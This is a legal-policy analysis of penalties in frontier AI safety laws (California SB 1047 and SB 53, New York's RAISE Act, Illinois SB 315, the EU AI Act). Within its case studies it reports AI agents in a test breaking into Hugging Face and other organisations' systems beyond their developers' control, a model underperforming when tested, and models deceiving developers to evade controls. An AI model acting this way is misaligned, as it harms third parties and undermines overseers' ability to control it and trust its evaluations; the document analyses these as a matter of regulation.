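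Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often AI developers break their safety protocols. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessments of compliance are limited, partly because most protocols are recent, public information is scarce and there are no standard audits.

At least one developer has been publicly accused of violating SB 53. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI's protocol required special safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

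OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability. It conceded that its protocol's wording was "ambiguous". It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on substitute tests. Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

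SB 1047's main penalty would have required showing harm or an imminent threat, but nobody in this dispute had to show either. Under SB 53, the argument is about what a few sentences written by the company mean. That is easier for a court to settle, but it gives companies a reason to word theirs carefully.

### The incentive to write vague protocols

Suppose one developer promises to run twenty named tests before each release, while its rival promises "appropriate testing". If the first runs nineteen, it has clearly broken its protocol and could face a fine. The rival could run five and argue that five were appropriate. A penalty for breaking a protocol therefore also discourages developers from writing specific protocols, and it may fall on the more careful company.

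Existing protocols leave plenty of room for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the protocols of twelve companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. All twelve scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept.

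Some of those scores are low because the field is young and the criteria are difficult. The scores also measure only what companies wrote, and a company could take excellent precautions but describe them badly, or describe poor ones well. Still, the researchers concluded that the vague wording made it hard to determine "whether commitments have been kept".

SB 53's fines can't have caused most of this vagueness, because the study appeared before the law took effect. But the fines give companies another reason to stay vague. A company can also weaken a promise before breaking it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification, and that the lack of change logs made it hard for outsiders to tell sensible revisions from retreats. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's minimum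 as adopting a voluntary plan, being honest about it and "changing it as needed".

Legislators could respond by specifying what a protocol must contain. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' existing commitments on every criterion would score 54 percent, which suggests that the companies have room to improve. The danger is that the state would then be writing the protocol, which Anthropic opposed in 2024 because best practice was immature.

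The state can avoid some of that danger by requiring each developer to name the tests it will run, the result that would stop a release and the person who decides, while leaving those choices to the developer. It can also require developers to explain every change publicly. Courts often interpret unclear contract terms against the party that wrote them, and legislators could tell courts to treat unclear protocol terms the same way. A developer could still choose easy tests, but anyone could see that it had done so.

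### Wrong rules and paper compliance

A company can obey a specific rule and be no safer. But Anthropic's warning about immature practice is weaker when the rule is a protocol the company can revise. If a test proves useless, the developer can drop it by publishing an amendment. The fine then applies to a company that drops the test without telling anyone, and it is hard to see what useful experiment that would prevent.

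Levine argued from the Cal/OSHA results that most workplace rules are not costly and useless. If they were, inspections that enforced them would have hurt firms without preventing injuries, and he found the opposite. But those rules drew on a long history of accidents. Stelling and colleagues point out that it may not be possible to learn from accidents in the same way with AI, because some of its possible harms are irreversible or global. Companies could supply some of the missing experience by reporting near misses and failed tests, which they can do before anyone agrees on the right precautions.

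Companies may also follow the letter of a good rule while defeating its purpose. In the studies that Cochrane reviewed, workers doubted that inspections did much good, partly because employers could fix violations temporarily to mislead the inspector. An AI developer required to test whether its model could help an amateur make a pathogen might assign unskilled testers for an afternoon, then truthfully report that they found no such ability. Even a test done in good faith can miss a dangerous capability if the model performs below its ability when tested.

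More rules about paperwork won't solve this, because the state needs people who can judge whether a test was serious. These could be outside evaluators with access to the model, or employees who know how the company ran the test and can report problems safely. An evaluator's opinion that a test was poor does not prove a violation unless the law or the protocol set a standard for it. Without such a standard, the state again has to argue about whether the developer took reasonable care.

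### Selective enforcement

When any breach can trigger a penalty, officials can choose whom to penalise. If every developer occasionally files a late report, an attorney general could sue the one that criticised her and ignore the rest. Vague protocols give her more discretion, because she can also choose which interpretation to enforce. Requiring harm removes some of that discretion, since she can't use a harmless late report as a pretext.

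Limiting penalties to actual harm or imminent threat doesn't remove every opportunity for abuse. Under SB 1047, even a minor injury could have led to a large fine, and the attorney general would still have decided whether to sue. Clear duties, published reasons for bringing or dropping a case, and fines in proportion to the breach would limit abuse whether penalties required harm or only noncompliance. A court would also have to agree that a violation had occurred.

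Officials may also enforce too little, because they tend to focus on companies where something has already gone wrong. An undated post from the Center for Progressive Reform reported that when OSHA used injury rates to choose which employers to inspect, it visited many that were fully compliant and missed others whose dangerous conditions had "not yet caused grave harm".

A lottery like OSHA's would stop officials from choosing whom to inspect, but they would still choose whom to sue. A lottery may be unnecessary for frontier AI. Stelling and colleagues found only twelve companies with published protocols, so a state with enough trained staff could check every developer its law covers each year.

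## When a threat counts as imminent

Under SB 1047, if a violation had hurt nobody, the state could collect the main penalty only if the violation was "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The meaning of "imminent" determines which of these violations a state can punish under a clause like this. Suppose a developer releases a model without the pathogen test it promised. The model turns out to be able to guide an amateur in making a pathogen, but nobody tries this for a year. If "imminent" means about to happen, the developer owes no penalty for that year. If it means only that a serious danger already exists, the developer could owe a penalty from the day of release.

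Judges have interpreted "imminent" in laws on waste and prisons, and Congress set a test for it in workplaces. The meanings differ, partly because a finding of imminence has different consequences under each law.

### Imminence in other laws

Under Section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure someone immediately or before ordinary enforcement could remove it. The section sets no fixed number of days, so more dangers count as imminent when ordinary enforcement is slow. If the usual citations would take three months to get a rotten scaffold repaired, and the scaffold could reasonably be expected to collapse within two, the danger is imminent even though nobody expects a collapse this week.

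In the text that OSHA publishes, the section also lets an employee who might be injured ask a court to make the Secretary of Labor seek an order, if the Secretary has arbitrarily refused to. But the section covers only death and serious physical harm, and it would be hard to say that either could "reasonably be expected" if the chance were one in a thousand.

"Imminent" has a broader meaning in waste law. The federal Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, which governs the handling and disposal of waste, lets private citizens sue over waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. In 1988, KFC Western found oil in the soil at its restaurant in Los Angeles and spent $211,000 removing the soil on the county's orders. Three years later it sued the Meghrigs, the land's former owners, to get the money back.

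The Supreme Court ruled 9–0 against KFC in *Meghrig v. KFC Western Inc* (1996). Justice O'Connor wrote that the site had to be dangerous at the time of the lawsuit, and KFC had already cleaned it up. Relying on a 1934 dictionary, she said an endangerment is imminent only if it "threaten[s] to occur immediately". But in the same paragraph, she quoted with approval an appeals court's view that the threat must exist now but its effects may come later.

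Those two statements are consistent if the danger has to be immediate but the injury does not. Oil seeping towards a well already endangers the people who drink from it, even if none of them falls ill for twenty years. The law's notice requirement supports this interpretation. A citizen has to give 90 days' notice before suing, with a limited exception for hazardous waste, and Congress would hardly have imposed that wait if it had meant to cover only dangers that would strike within days.

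Even in waste law, a danger does not count as imminent just because it might return. Environmental Law Reporter's *Crandall v. Denver, City & County of* summarises a case about airport employees who complained of the health risk from aircraft deicing fluid. The airport had stopped full deicing of aircraft at the gates, but the employees argued that it might start again. The court ruled against them because nothing happening at the airport, or expected soon, would threaten anyone's health.

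Prisoners face a stricter test. Under federal law, some prisoners who have repeatedly filed failed lawsuits must pay the fees in advance to sue again, unless they are in imminent danger of serious physical injury. Following an appeals court, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin limited this exception to cases in which "time is pressing" and the threat is "real and proximate". It refused to apply the exception to a prisoner who said he had been in danger between 1998 and 2000. The stricter test makes some sense, because a generous one would undo a rule meant to limit lawsuits.

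California's legislators used the word again in SB 53. According to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer normally has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. SB 53 doesn't define "imminent" either, but the uncertainty matters much less to a developer than it would have under SB 1047, because a company that isn't sure can report early.

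The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and most kinds of critical safety incident require that somebody has already been hurt. In a July 2025 draft, described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), any theft of model weights counted as one. By September, the same committee's later analysis of SB 53 (2025) notes, legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". If a developer now learns that terrorists have stolen its weights and are preparing an attack, SB 53 doesn't require it to report the theft until someone is killed or injured, even if the attack is imminent.

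### A narrow and a broad reading of SB 1047

SB 1047 did not define "imminent" or "public safety." On a narrow reading, a violation was an imminent threat only if it was likely to cause serious harm within hours or days unless someone intervened. On a broad reading, a violation qualified if it had already created a serious danger to the public, even if an attack was months away or never came.

The best argument for the narrow reading comes from the rest of the bill. SB 1047 prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, but the penalty clause required an "imminent risk". If every unreasonable risk was also imminent, the drafters had no reason to use a different word. The clause's history also supports the narrow reading, because legislators added the condition in August 2024 after complaints about premature enforcement. They are unlikely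 to have answered those complaints by allowing a fine on the day of a risky release.

The attorney general could have argued that the clause refers to a risk or threat, not to an imminent harm, and that, as in *Meghrig*, a risk can exist long before anyone suffers from it. In the bill's opening findings, the California Legislature also listed "novel threats to public safety and security" that AI might create, including by enabling the creation of biological weapons. Somebody can create a weapon months before using it, so the legislators apparently thought public safety could be threatened well before an attack.

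She might even have argued that "imminent" applies only to "risk", so that any threat to public safety would qualify. That reading is grammatically possible, but it would make "imminent" almost pointless.

*Meghrig* would have supported a broad reading of SB 1047 less than it first appears. The waste law covers waste that "may" present a danger, while SB 1047 required a violation that "constitutes" one. A court would probably have leaned towards a narrow reading, mainly because the bill used "unreasonable risk" elsewhere, but it could have done so without requiring the harm to be only hours away.

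The better view is that the threat had to be imminent when the developer broke the rule, even if it had passed by the time the attorney general sued. KFC lost because the danger was over before it sued, but citizens can use that part of the waste law only to get court orders, which are no use against a danger that has passed. A penalty is for past conduct, so it would make little sense to let a developer escape one by removing the danger the day before the attorney general filed her case.

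### The intrusion into Hugging Face

SB 1047 never became law, so no company can owe a penalty under it. The AI incidents of 2026 are useful here only for testing the bill's wording, assuming the models were large and expensive enough for it to cover.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, between July 11 and 13 the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). They also got into four accounts on four other services, according to *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (The News International, 2026). Hugging Face's timeline covers four and a half days and about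 17,600 actions, none of which involved a human.

The downloaded code probably would have satisfied the harm condition. Private code is property, much as secret model weights are, and this code belonged to someone other than OpenAI, so a penalty would not have punished OpenAI for its own loss. OpenAI could have argued that "theft" requires a thief who intends to steal. The bill's definition of critical harm avoids this problem by covering conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, but the penalty clause has no such wording. A court would probably have rejected the argument because the bill was partly about models that act on their own, but a drafter could easily have ruled it out.

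The attorney general might have had more trouble proving a violation. Several of SB 1047's main duties, including the ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk, did not apply while a developer was only training a model or carrying out a "reasonable evaluation" of it. These agents were taking part in an evaluation, so the attorney general would have had to show that the evaluation was unreasonable or that OpenAI had broken a duty that applied before training, such as the duty to follow its own protocol.

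*Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that some security researchers blame human error in setting up the test environment. That might have helped her case, because such a mistake is easier to call unreasonable than an escape nobody could have foreseen. Late reporting would have been a weaker basis for one. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, so it would have met the bill's 72-hour deadline if it had told the attorney general at the same time.

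Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish full records of what the agents did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cybersecurity work. His decision not to sue would not have prevented the state from seeking a penalty.

Suppose the agents had entered the same systems but taken and damaged nothing. The harm condition would not have applied, and the penalty would have depended on what "imminent" means. On the narrow reading, the state probably would have lost. The agents broke in to achieve a goal in a test, and there is no sign they were about to injure anyone or disable anything people's safety depended on.

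On the broad reading, the state would have had a reasonable case. Agents that were very good at hacking had been active on other companies' systems for days, outside OpenAI's control and without its knowledge. The attorney general could have quoted OpenAI's own description of the episode as a "warning shot". OpenAI might have cited Matt Suiche, an engineer at the cybersecurity company Tolmo, who says in Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) that such breaches are possible with technology available well beyond the leading AI companies. If others can do the same, one more set of agents adds less to the danger the public faces. But those others would still have to choose a target and decide to break in, and the agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI deciding that they should.

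By its own dating, OpenAI noticed the activity six days after the intrusion ended. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said that a company under attack from a frontier model needs comparable tools "within hours or even minutes". An attorney general can't bring a case that fast. When the threat is a cyberattack by AI agents, the narrow reading would therefore seldom let the state step in before the harm, and would mostly let it punish near misses after they were over.

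### Other breaches, and a model classed as Critical

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. A court would have had to apply SB 1047's harm condition to each breach separately. Copying an organisation's private files or deleting its data would probably have met the condition. If a model got in and went no further, the organisation might still have spent a lot of money checking and rebuilding its computers, and the court would have had to decide whether that expense was "harm to property". If the expense counted, almost any intrusion would have met the harm condition, and the meaning of "imminent" would hardly have mattered. If it didn't count, the state would have had to prove a threat to public safety, and on the narrow reading it would probably have failed unless the organisation ran something like a hospital or a water supply.

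Another of the year's incidents involved access to an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The harm condition could have been a serious obstacle for the state here, because it doesn't cover loss of privacy. An AI agent that opened a million people's medical records without altering or copying them might not have met the condition, although most people would call that serious harm. The agent might have posed an imminent threat on the broad reading if it could have changed information that doctors use to treat patients. If it could only read the records, even the broad reading would have been hard to apply, because an invasion of privacy is not obviously a threat to *safety*.

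Harm to people outside California could also have counted, because SB 1047's penalty clause refers to harm to "another human" without saying where that person must be. By contrast, the bill's definition of critical infrastructure covers only systems whose failure would have a debilitating effect "in the state", so the drafters evidently knew how to limit a provision to California and didn't limit the penalty clause that way.

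OpenAI's decision to class its model GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyber risk did not itself harm anyone. It would not have violated SB 1047 either. The bill would have required developers to assess what their models could do, and a company that reported an alarming result would have been complying with that requirement.

Suppose a company puts a model in its own Critical category, then releases it without the safeguards that its protocol requires. No attack has happened yet. On the narrow reading, the attorney general needs evidence that somebody is about to use the model in an attack, which she is unlikely to have. On the broad reading, the company's own classification is good evidence that the danger already exists. She would also have an assessment of the critical harms the model might cause, which SB 1047 would have required the developer to send her within 30 days of first using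 the model. From it she could learn how bad an attack could be, but not when to expect one.

Under the broad reading, a developer with a borderline result has a reason to choose the lower category if a frank classification would help the state prove an imminent threat. SB 1047 required developers to keep detailed records of their tests, which would have made an outright lie risky, but developers might still have been tempted to interpret doubtful results favourably.

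### What a drafter could define

The table assumes that each developer had violated SB 1047 and that the violation led to the result described.

| Event | Actual harm | Imminent threat, narrow reading | Imminent threat, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| An intrusion that took and damaged nothing | Only if the cost of checking and repair counts | Probably not | Arguably |
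| Access to health records, without copying or changes | Probably not | Probably not | Arguably, if the records could be altered |
| Release of a Critical model without required safeguards, before any attack | No | Probably not | Probably |

The choice of reading would not have affected the penalty for the Hugging Face intrusion itself, because the stolen code would probably have been enough to justify it. It would have determined whether the state could penalize a careless release that nobody had yet exploited, and it might have done the same for an intrusion that did no damage. These are the cases in which the state could have punished a dangerous violation before it hurt anyone.

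A drafter could settle much of this in a few sentences, most easily the kind of harm. Section 13 and SB 53 both refer to death or serious physical injury, which is clearer than "public safety" but would leave out an attack that wiped out a bank's records or the exposure of medical files. A drafter who wants to cover those harms would have to name them.

The law should also require courts to judge whether a threat was imminent as of the time of the violation, based on what the developer knew or should have known then. A developer could not escape a penalty by fixing the problem before the lawsuit, and it would not be liable for a danger that nobody could have recognised at the time.

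Section 13 offers a better guide to how soon the harm must be than a fixed number of days. A drafter could define a threat as imminent if serious harm could reasonably be expected before a court could prevent it. This works well for stolen weights. A court can order a company to withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't retrieve copies from a foreign intelligence service, so any attack that could reasonably be expected from the theft would come before a court could prevent it. The same is true of an open-source release once people have downloaded it.

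That definition would still exclude unlikely disasters, because nobody would reasonably expect a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, however close it is. A drafter could borrow "may present" from the waste law, or require less certainty when the possible harm is greater, so that a 1 percent chance of killing ten thousand people would count but a 1 percent chance of a broken wrist would not. But a court applying the second rule would be deciding whether the risk was unreasonable, so the drafter might as well make unreasonable risk the trigger and leave out "imminent".

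## Penalties in the frontier AI laws passed since 2025

In June 2025, New York's legislators passed a bill that banned the release of any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state could have fined a developer up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, even if nobody had been hurt and no attack was imminent. By March 2026, legislators had repealed the ban and cut both maximum fines by 90 percent. The replacement and the law that Illinois enacted in July 2026 both largely copy California's SB 53.

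None of these three laws makes harm or an imminent threat a condition of a penalty. They mostly require developers to publish plans, report incidents, tell the truth and keep their promises. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million.

### California's SB 53

SB 53's penalty clause applies to large developers, which train frontier models and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The attorney general can seek a penalty if one of them:

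- fails to publish a required document, or to send it to the state
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its own framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

Under California's penalty clause, the civil penalty depends on "the severity of the violation" and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The clause has no rule for counting violations. If a developer skips ten tests it promised to run, a court could find one violation or ten, so the cap could be $1 million or $10 million.

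The framework a developer publishes must also cover ten subjects listed in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased model weights and manages risks from models that only its own staff use. A developer that leaves one out could be fined. But it only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so a developer that does very little outside assessment could probably comply by saying so.

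SB 53 contains no general duty to be careful, although legislators wrote in its opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". A developer that writes a weak framework and follows it fully therefore owes no penalty, even if it releases a dangerous model.

The ban on misleading statements has an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, but the duty to follow the framework has no such exception. A developer that sincerely misreads a commitment in its framework could therefore be penalized for breaking it, even if it avoids a penalty for saying it had complied.

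Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but don't face these penalties. They must publish basic information about new models, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a start-up with $100 million in revenue lies about a pathogen test, it violates SB 53 but could be fined only under another law.

The law is also unclear about which version of a developer's framework applies between a change and its publication. A developer has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and explain why it made the change. Suppose it drops a test on March 1, releases a model on March 10 and publishes the change on March 30. It could argue that it followed the framework in force on the day of release, although outsiders could not have known what that framework was. The attorney general could reply that an unpublished change doesn't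 count.

SB 53 allows fines before harm occurs but drops the attorney general's express power to seek injunctions, which SB 1047's supporters had relied on. Its only injunction clause protects whistleblowers, who can also sue over retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees. The attorney general might still be able to get an injunction under California's unfair competition law, which covers business practices that violate other statutes, because SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. But a court might not agree, since SB 53 also sets out its own specific remedy.

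Reporting duties still depend partly on harm, because three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require it. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A developer that does not report a theft of its model weights that caused no harm might still owe a penalty if it promised better security in its framework.

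### New York's RAISE Act before and after the amendment

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators that they would amend it. The version she signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), allowed a civil penalty for violating any of its duties and let the attorney general ask for an injunction.

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the whole article and put a new one in its place. Four of the original duties disappeared. Developers no longer have to:

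- install appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the act defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, by one of two listed routes
- hold back a model if releasing it would create such a risk
- keep records of their tests that are detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them
- show the state their protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law requires

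Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* summarises the amendment as three changes: fewer developers count as large, the penalties are lower and the law takes effect later. The law firm is right that most of the transparency rules survived, but its summary omits that the amendment also removed the duty to implement safeguards and the ban on dangerous releases. Only those two provisions would have let New York penalise a developer for a bad safety decision that didn't break the developer's own promises.

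The amendments also narrowed the reporting duty. Under the original act, a developer had to report the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of its controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended act instead requires developers to report the four kinds of incident listed in California's law. It keeps New York's 72-hour deadline, whereas California allows 15 days.

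The original act would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after it became law. It probably would have required OpenAI to notify New York when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. Under the amended definition, an intrusion that injures nobody is unlikely to be reportable unless the model also deceived its developer.

The amended act also subjects fewer companies to penalties. The original act covered a company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such models. The amended act uses California's revenue threshold instead, so a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has almost no revenue is exempt from the fines, however powerful its model.

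Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* reproduces the new penalty clause, which lists the same four failures as California's. It caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. There is no injunction clause, but New York's attorney general might still be able to use a general power to seek court orders against businesses that repeatedly break the law.

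The clause also preserves a developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for a harm. That made more sense when the act imposed duties concerning critical harm. Now the state doesn't have to prove any harm to collect a penalty, so the argument would mostly help a developer show that its violation was not severe.

The amendment also gave New York a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will receive incident reports and can make rules, including rules that require more disclosure. Large developers must file a statement about their ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs. After a hearing, the office itself can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that the statement is missing or contains uncorrected false information.

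The two states' frameworks also differ in the description they require, although Morrison Foerster calls them identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A framework full of phrases such as "where appropriate" might satisfy California's law but not New York's. New York's new office could use its rulemaking power to specify how much detail is enough.

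### Illinois and the European Union

Illinois added a fifth ground for a penalty to the four in California's law. Under the version of SB 315 that the state Senate first passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly, a large developer can owe a penalty if it fails to have an outside auditor check its compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* reports that the signed act caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York.

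A developer faces a penalty for missing the audit, but not for getting a bad result. A bad result could still show the attorney general that the developer had broken its framework, which is a separate ground for a penalty. Without the audit, the attorney general might learn of a skipped test only if an employee reported it.

Illinois's frontier AI safety law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties don't begin until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). During 2027, the state won't be able to fine developers for breaking their frameworks, because the law won't yet require them to have one.

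In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalty. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits based on violations of their acts. California's SB 53 does not expressly rule them out.

The European Union allows much larger fines. Under Article 101 of its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies to companies with more than €500 million in turnover, so a company with €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

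Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models without showing harm, but it must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The American state laws don't require that finding. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act's rules on these models, giving it misleading information, denying it access to a model or ignoring a measure it has requested. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, so the Commission can fine them for weak precautions even if they never promised stronger ones.

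The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine began on August 2, 2026, a year after providers' duties began. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | Orders to prevent harm | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | Express clause only for whistleblowers | January 2026 |
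| New York RAISE Act, as first signed | $10 million, then $30 million | Attorney general | Yes | Due in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general, with a state office for missing disclosure statements | No express clause | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | Attorney general, with a state agency for missing disclosure statements | None in the penalty section | January 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
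| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | The Commission can request a restriction or recall | August 2026 |

### What the states gave up for an earlier penalty

California's legislators removed the harm condition in SB 53 but gave up much of SB 1047 in return. For a model that used $1 billion of computing power, SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at $100 million, while SB 53 caps it at $1 million. SB 53 also omits the attorney general's power to recover damages and obtain injunctions, and developers' duties to take reasonable care and to withhold an unreasonably dangerous model.

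SB 53's earlier trigger may do little more than make up for its lower cap. The deterrence example above used invented probabilities: a 0.5 percent chance of paying a harm-triggered penalty and a 40 percent chance of paying one for noncompliance. At those rates, the expected penalty for skipping a promised test on the $1 billion model is $500,000 under SB 1047 and $400,000 under SB 53. For cheaper models, the expected penalty is higher under SB 53.

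New York's amendments lowered the penalty cap and narrowed developers' duties. They did not let the state seek penalties any earlier, because the original act already allowed penalties without harm. If the state received anything in exchange, it was the new office and a text that matches California's.

The next table compares what a large developer might owe the state in five situations, counting only civil penalties for a first violation. Nobody gets hurt in the first four situations.

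| Situation | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as first signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never publishes its protocol | Nothing | Up to $1 million | Up to $10 million |
| It skips a pathogen test that it promised | Nothing, unless the violation is an imminent threat | Up to $1 million | Up to $10 million |
| It never promised the test and releases a dangerous model | Nothing, unless the violation is an imminent threat | Probably nothing | Up to $10 million if the risk was unreasonable |
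| Weak security lets a thief copy its weights | Probably up to 10 percent of the cost of computing power | Up to $1 million if it broke its framework | Up to $10 million if its safeguards were inadequate |
| It breaks its protocol and an attack that it should have prevented kills sixty people | Up to 10 percent of the cost of computing power | Up to $1 million | Up to $10 million |

The third situation is the biggest gap in SB 53, and it shows why removing a harm condition doesn't always make a law stricter. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court to stop the release before anyone was hurt, but under SB 53 there may be no violation to sue over.

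In the last situation, a judge could treat sixty deaths as evidence that the violation was severe, but still couldn't impose a penalty above $1 million for it. The victims' families would have to sue for damages under other laws.

### The arguments over duties and fines

In New York, the strongest objections were to the RAISE Act's vague duties. Hochul wrote when she signed it that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). While the bill awaited her signature, the libertarian Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* had similarly argued that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk, and that legislators would have little say as safety standards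 developed.

The attorney general would have had less discretion than the complaint suggests, because a court would have made the final decision on any penalty. But the complaint identifies a real difficulty, since reasonable experts disagree about how dangerous a new model is. A developer that guessed wrong could have owed $10 million for a release that hurt nobody.

However, this argument justifies only half of what New York did. If "unreasonable risk" is too vague, legislators can define or delete it without also cutting the fine for failing to publish a document, a duty that is already specific. The lower caps need a separate defence. One possibility is that $10 million is too much for a paperwork error, but a judge could already have awarded less.

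Two other explanations for the lower caps are more plausible. Hochul may have wanted New York's law to match California's, which would make it easier for companies to comply with both, or she may have been responding to lobbying. aggregoctt's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, a repost of a news story, says that she proposed scaling the bill back after the tech industry lobbied against it. Citing the New York Times, it also says that she signed the original bill under a deal in which legislators promised to make her changes the next year.

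One supporter of the original bill, quoted in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, said that it held companies to "even less than what they promised". This fairly described the duty to publish and follow a protocol, since the leading companies had already said they would do so. It was less accurate for the ban on unreasonably risky releases, because a company could break that ban while keeping every promise it had made.

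Some of the bill's stricter provisions were dropped before Hochul became involved. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The version she signed in December also lacked them.

California legislators had advice from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of academics and other experts that Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. In SB 53's findings, the legislators praised the group's principles and emphasised transparency, incident reports and whistleblowers. None of the sixteen findings mentions penalties, so they don't explain why the cap is $1 million or why legislators dropped the harm condition.

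Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the company would have preferred federal rules but didn't think AI development would wait for them. Anthropic also approved of the working group's principle of "trust but verify" and thought SB 53 followed it by requiring disclosure instead of prescribing technical measures.

Three of SB 53's four grounds for a penalty match the early enforcement that Anthropic asked California in 2024 to keep. But the law doesn't provide the clearer liability for catastrophes that the company also wanted.

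Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), however, mentions concerns about SB 53 from OpenAI and similar companies. Senator Wiener replied that opposition showed the legislation was "actually doing something". Neither the reported concerns nor his reply deals much with the penalty clause.

By 2026, OpenAI had softened its position on such state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 315, according to the Daily Herald, and the bill passed the state House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against. The companies' support suggests that the largest developers can accept penalties without a harm condition when the duties are clear and the fines are small, though they might not accept such penalties with SB 1047's caps.

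### Enforcement so far

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force during 2026. By early December, there appeared to be no public report of a penalty case under it. This is weak evidence that developers have complied, because the law had been in force for only eleven months, investigations are often confidential, and Wiener himself said in February that it was too early to judge whether the law was working.

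The best-known allegation is still the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards. OpenAI denies the claim but admits that its framework was ambiguous.

SB 53's text limits how much that admission helps OpenAI. If a court decided that the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI's honest belief that it didn't would not be a defence to the charge of breaking the framework. The belief might still persuade the judge that the violation was not severe, and it might bring OpenAI's public statements that it had complied under the good-faith exception.

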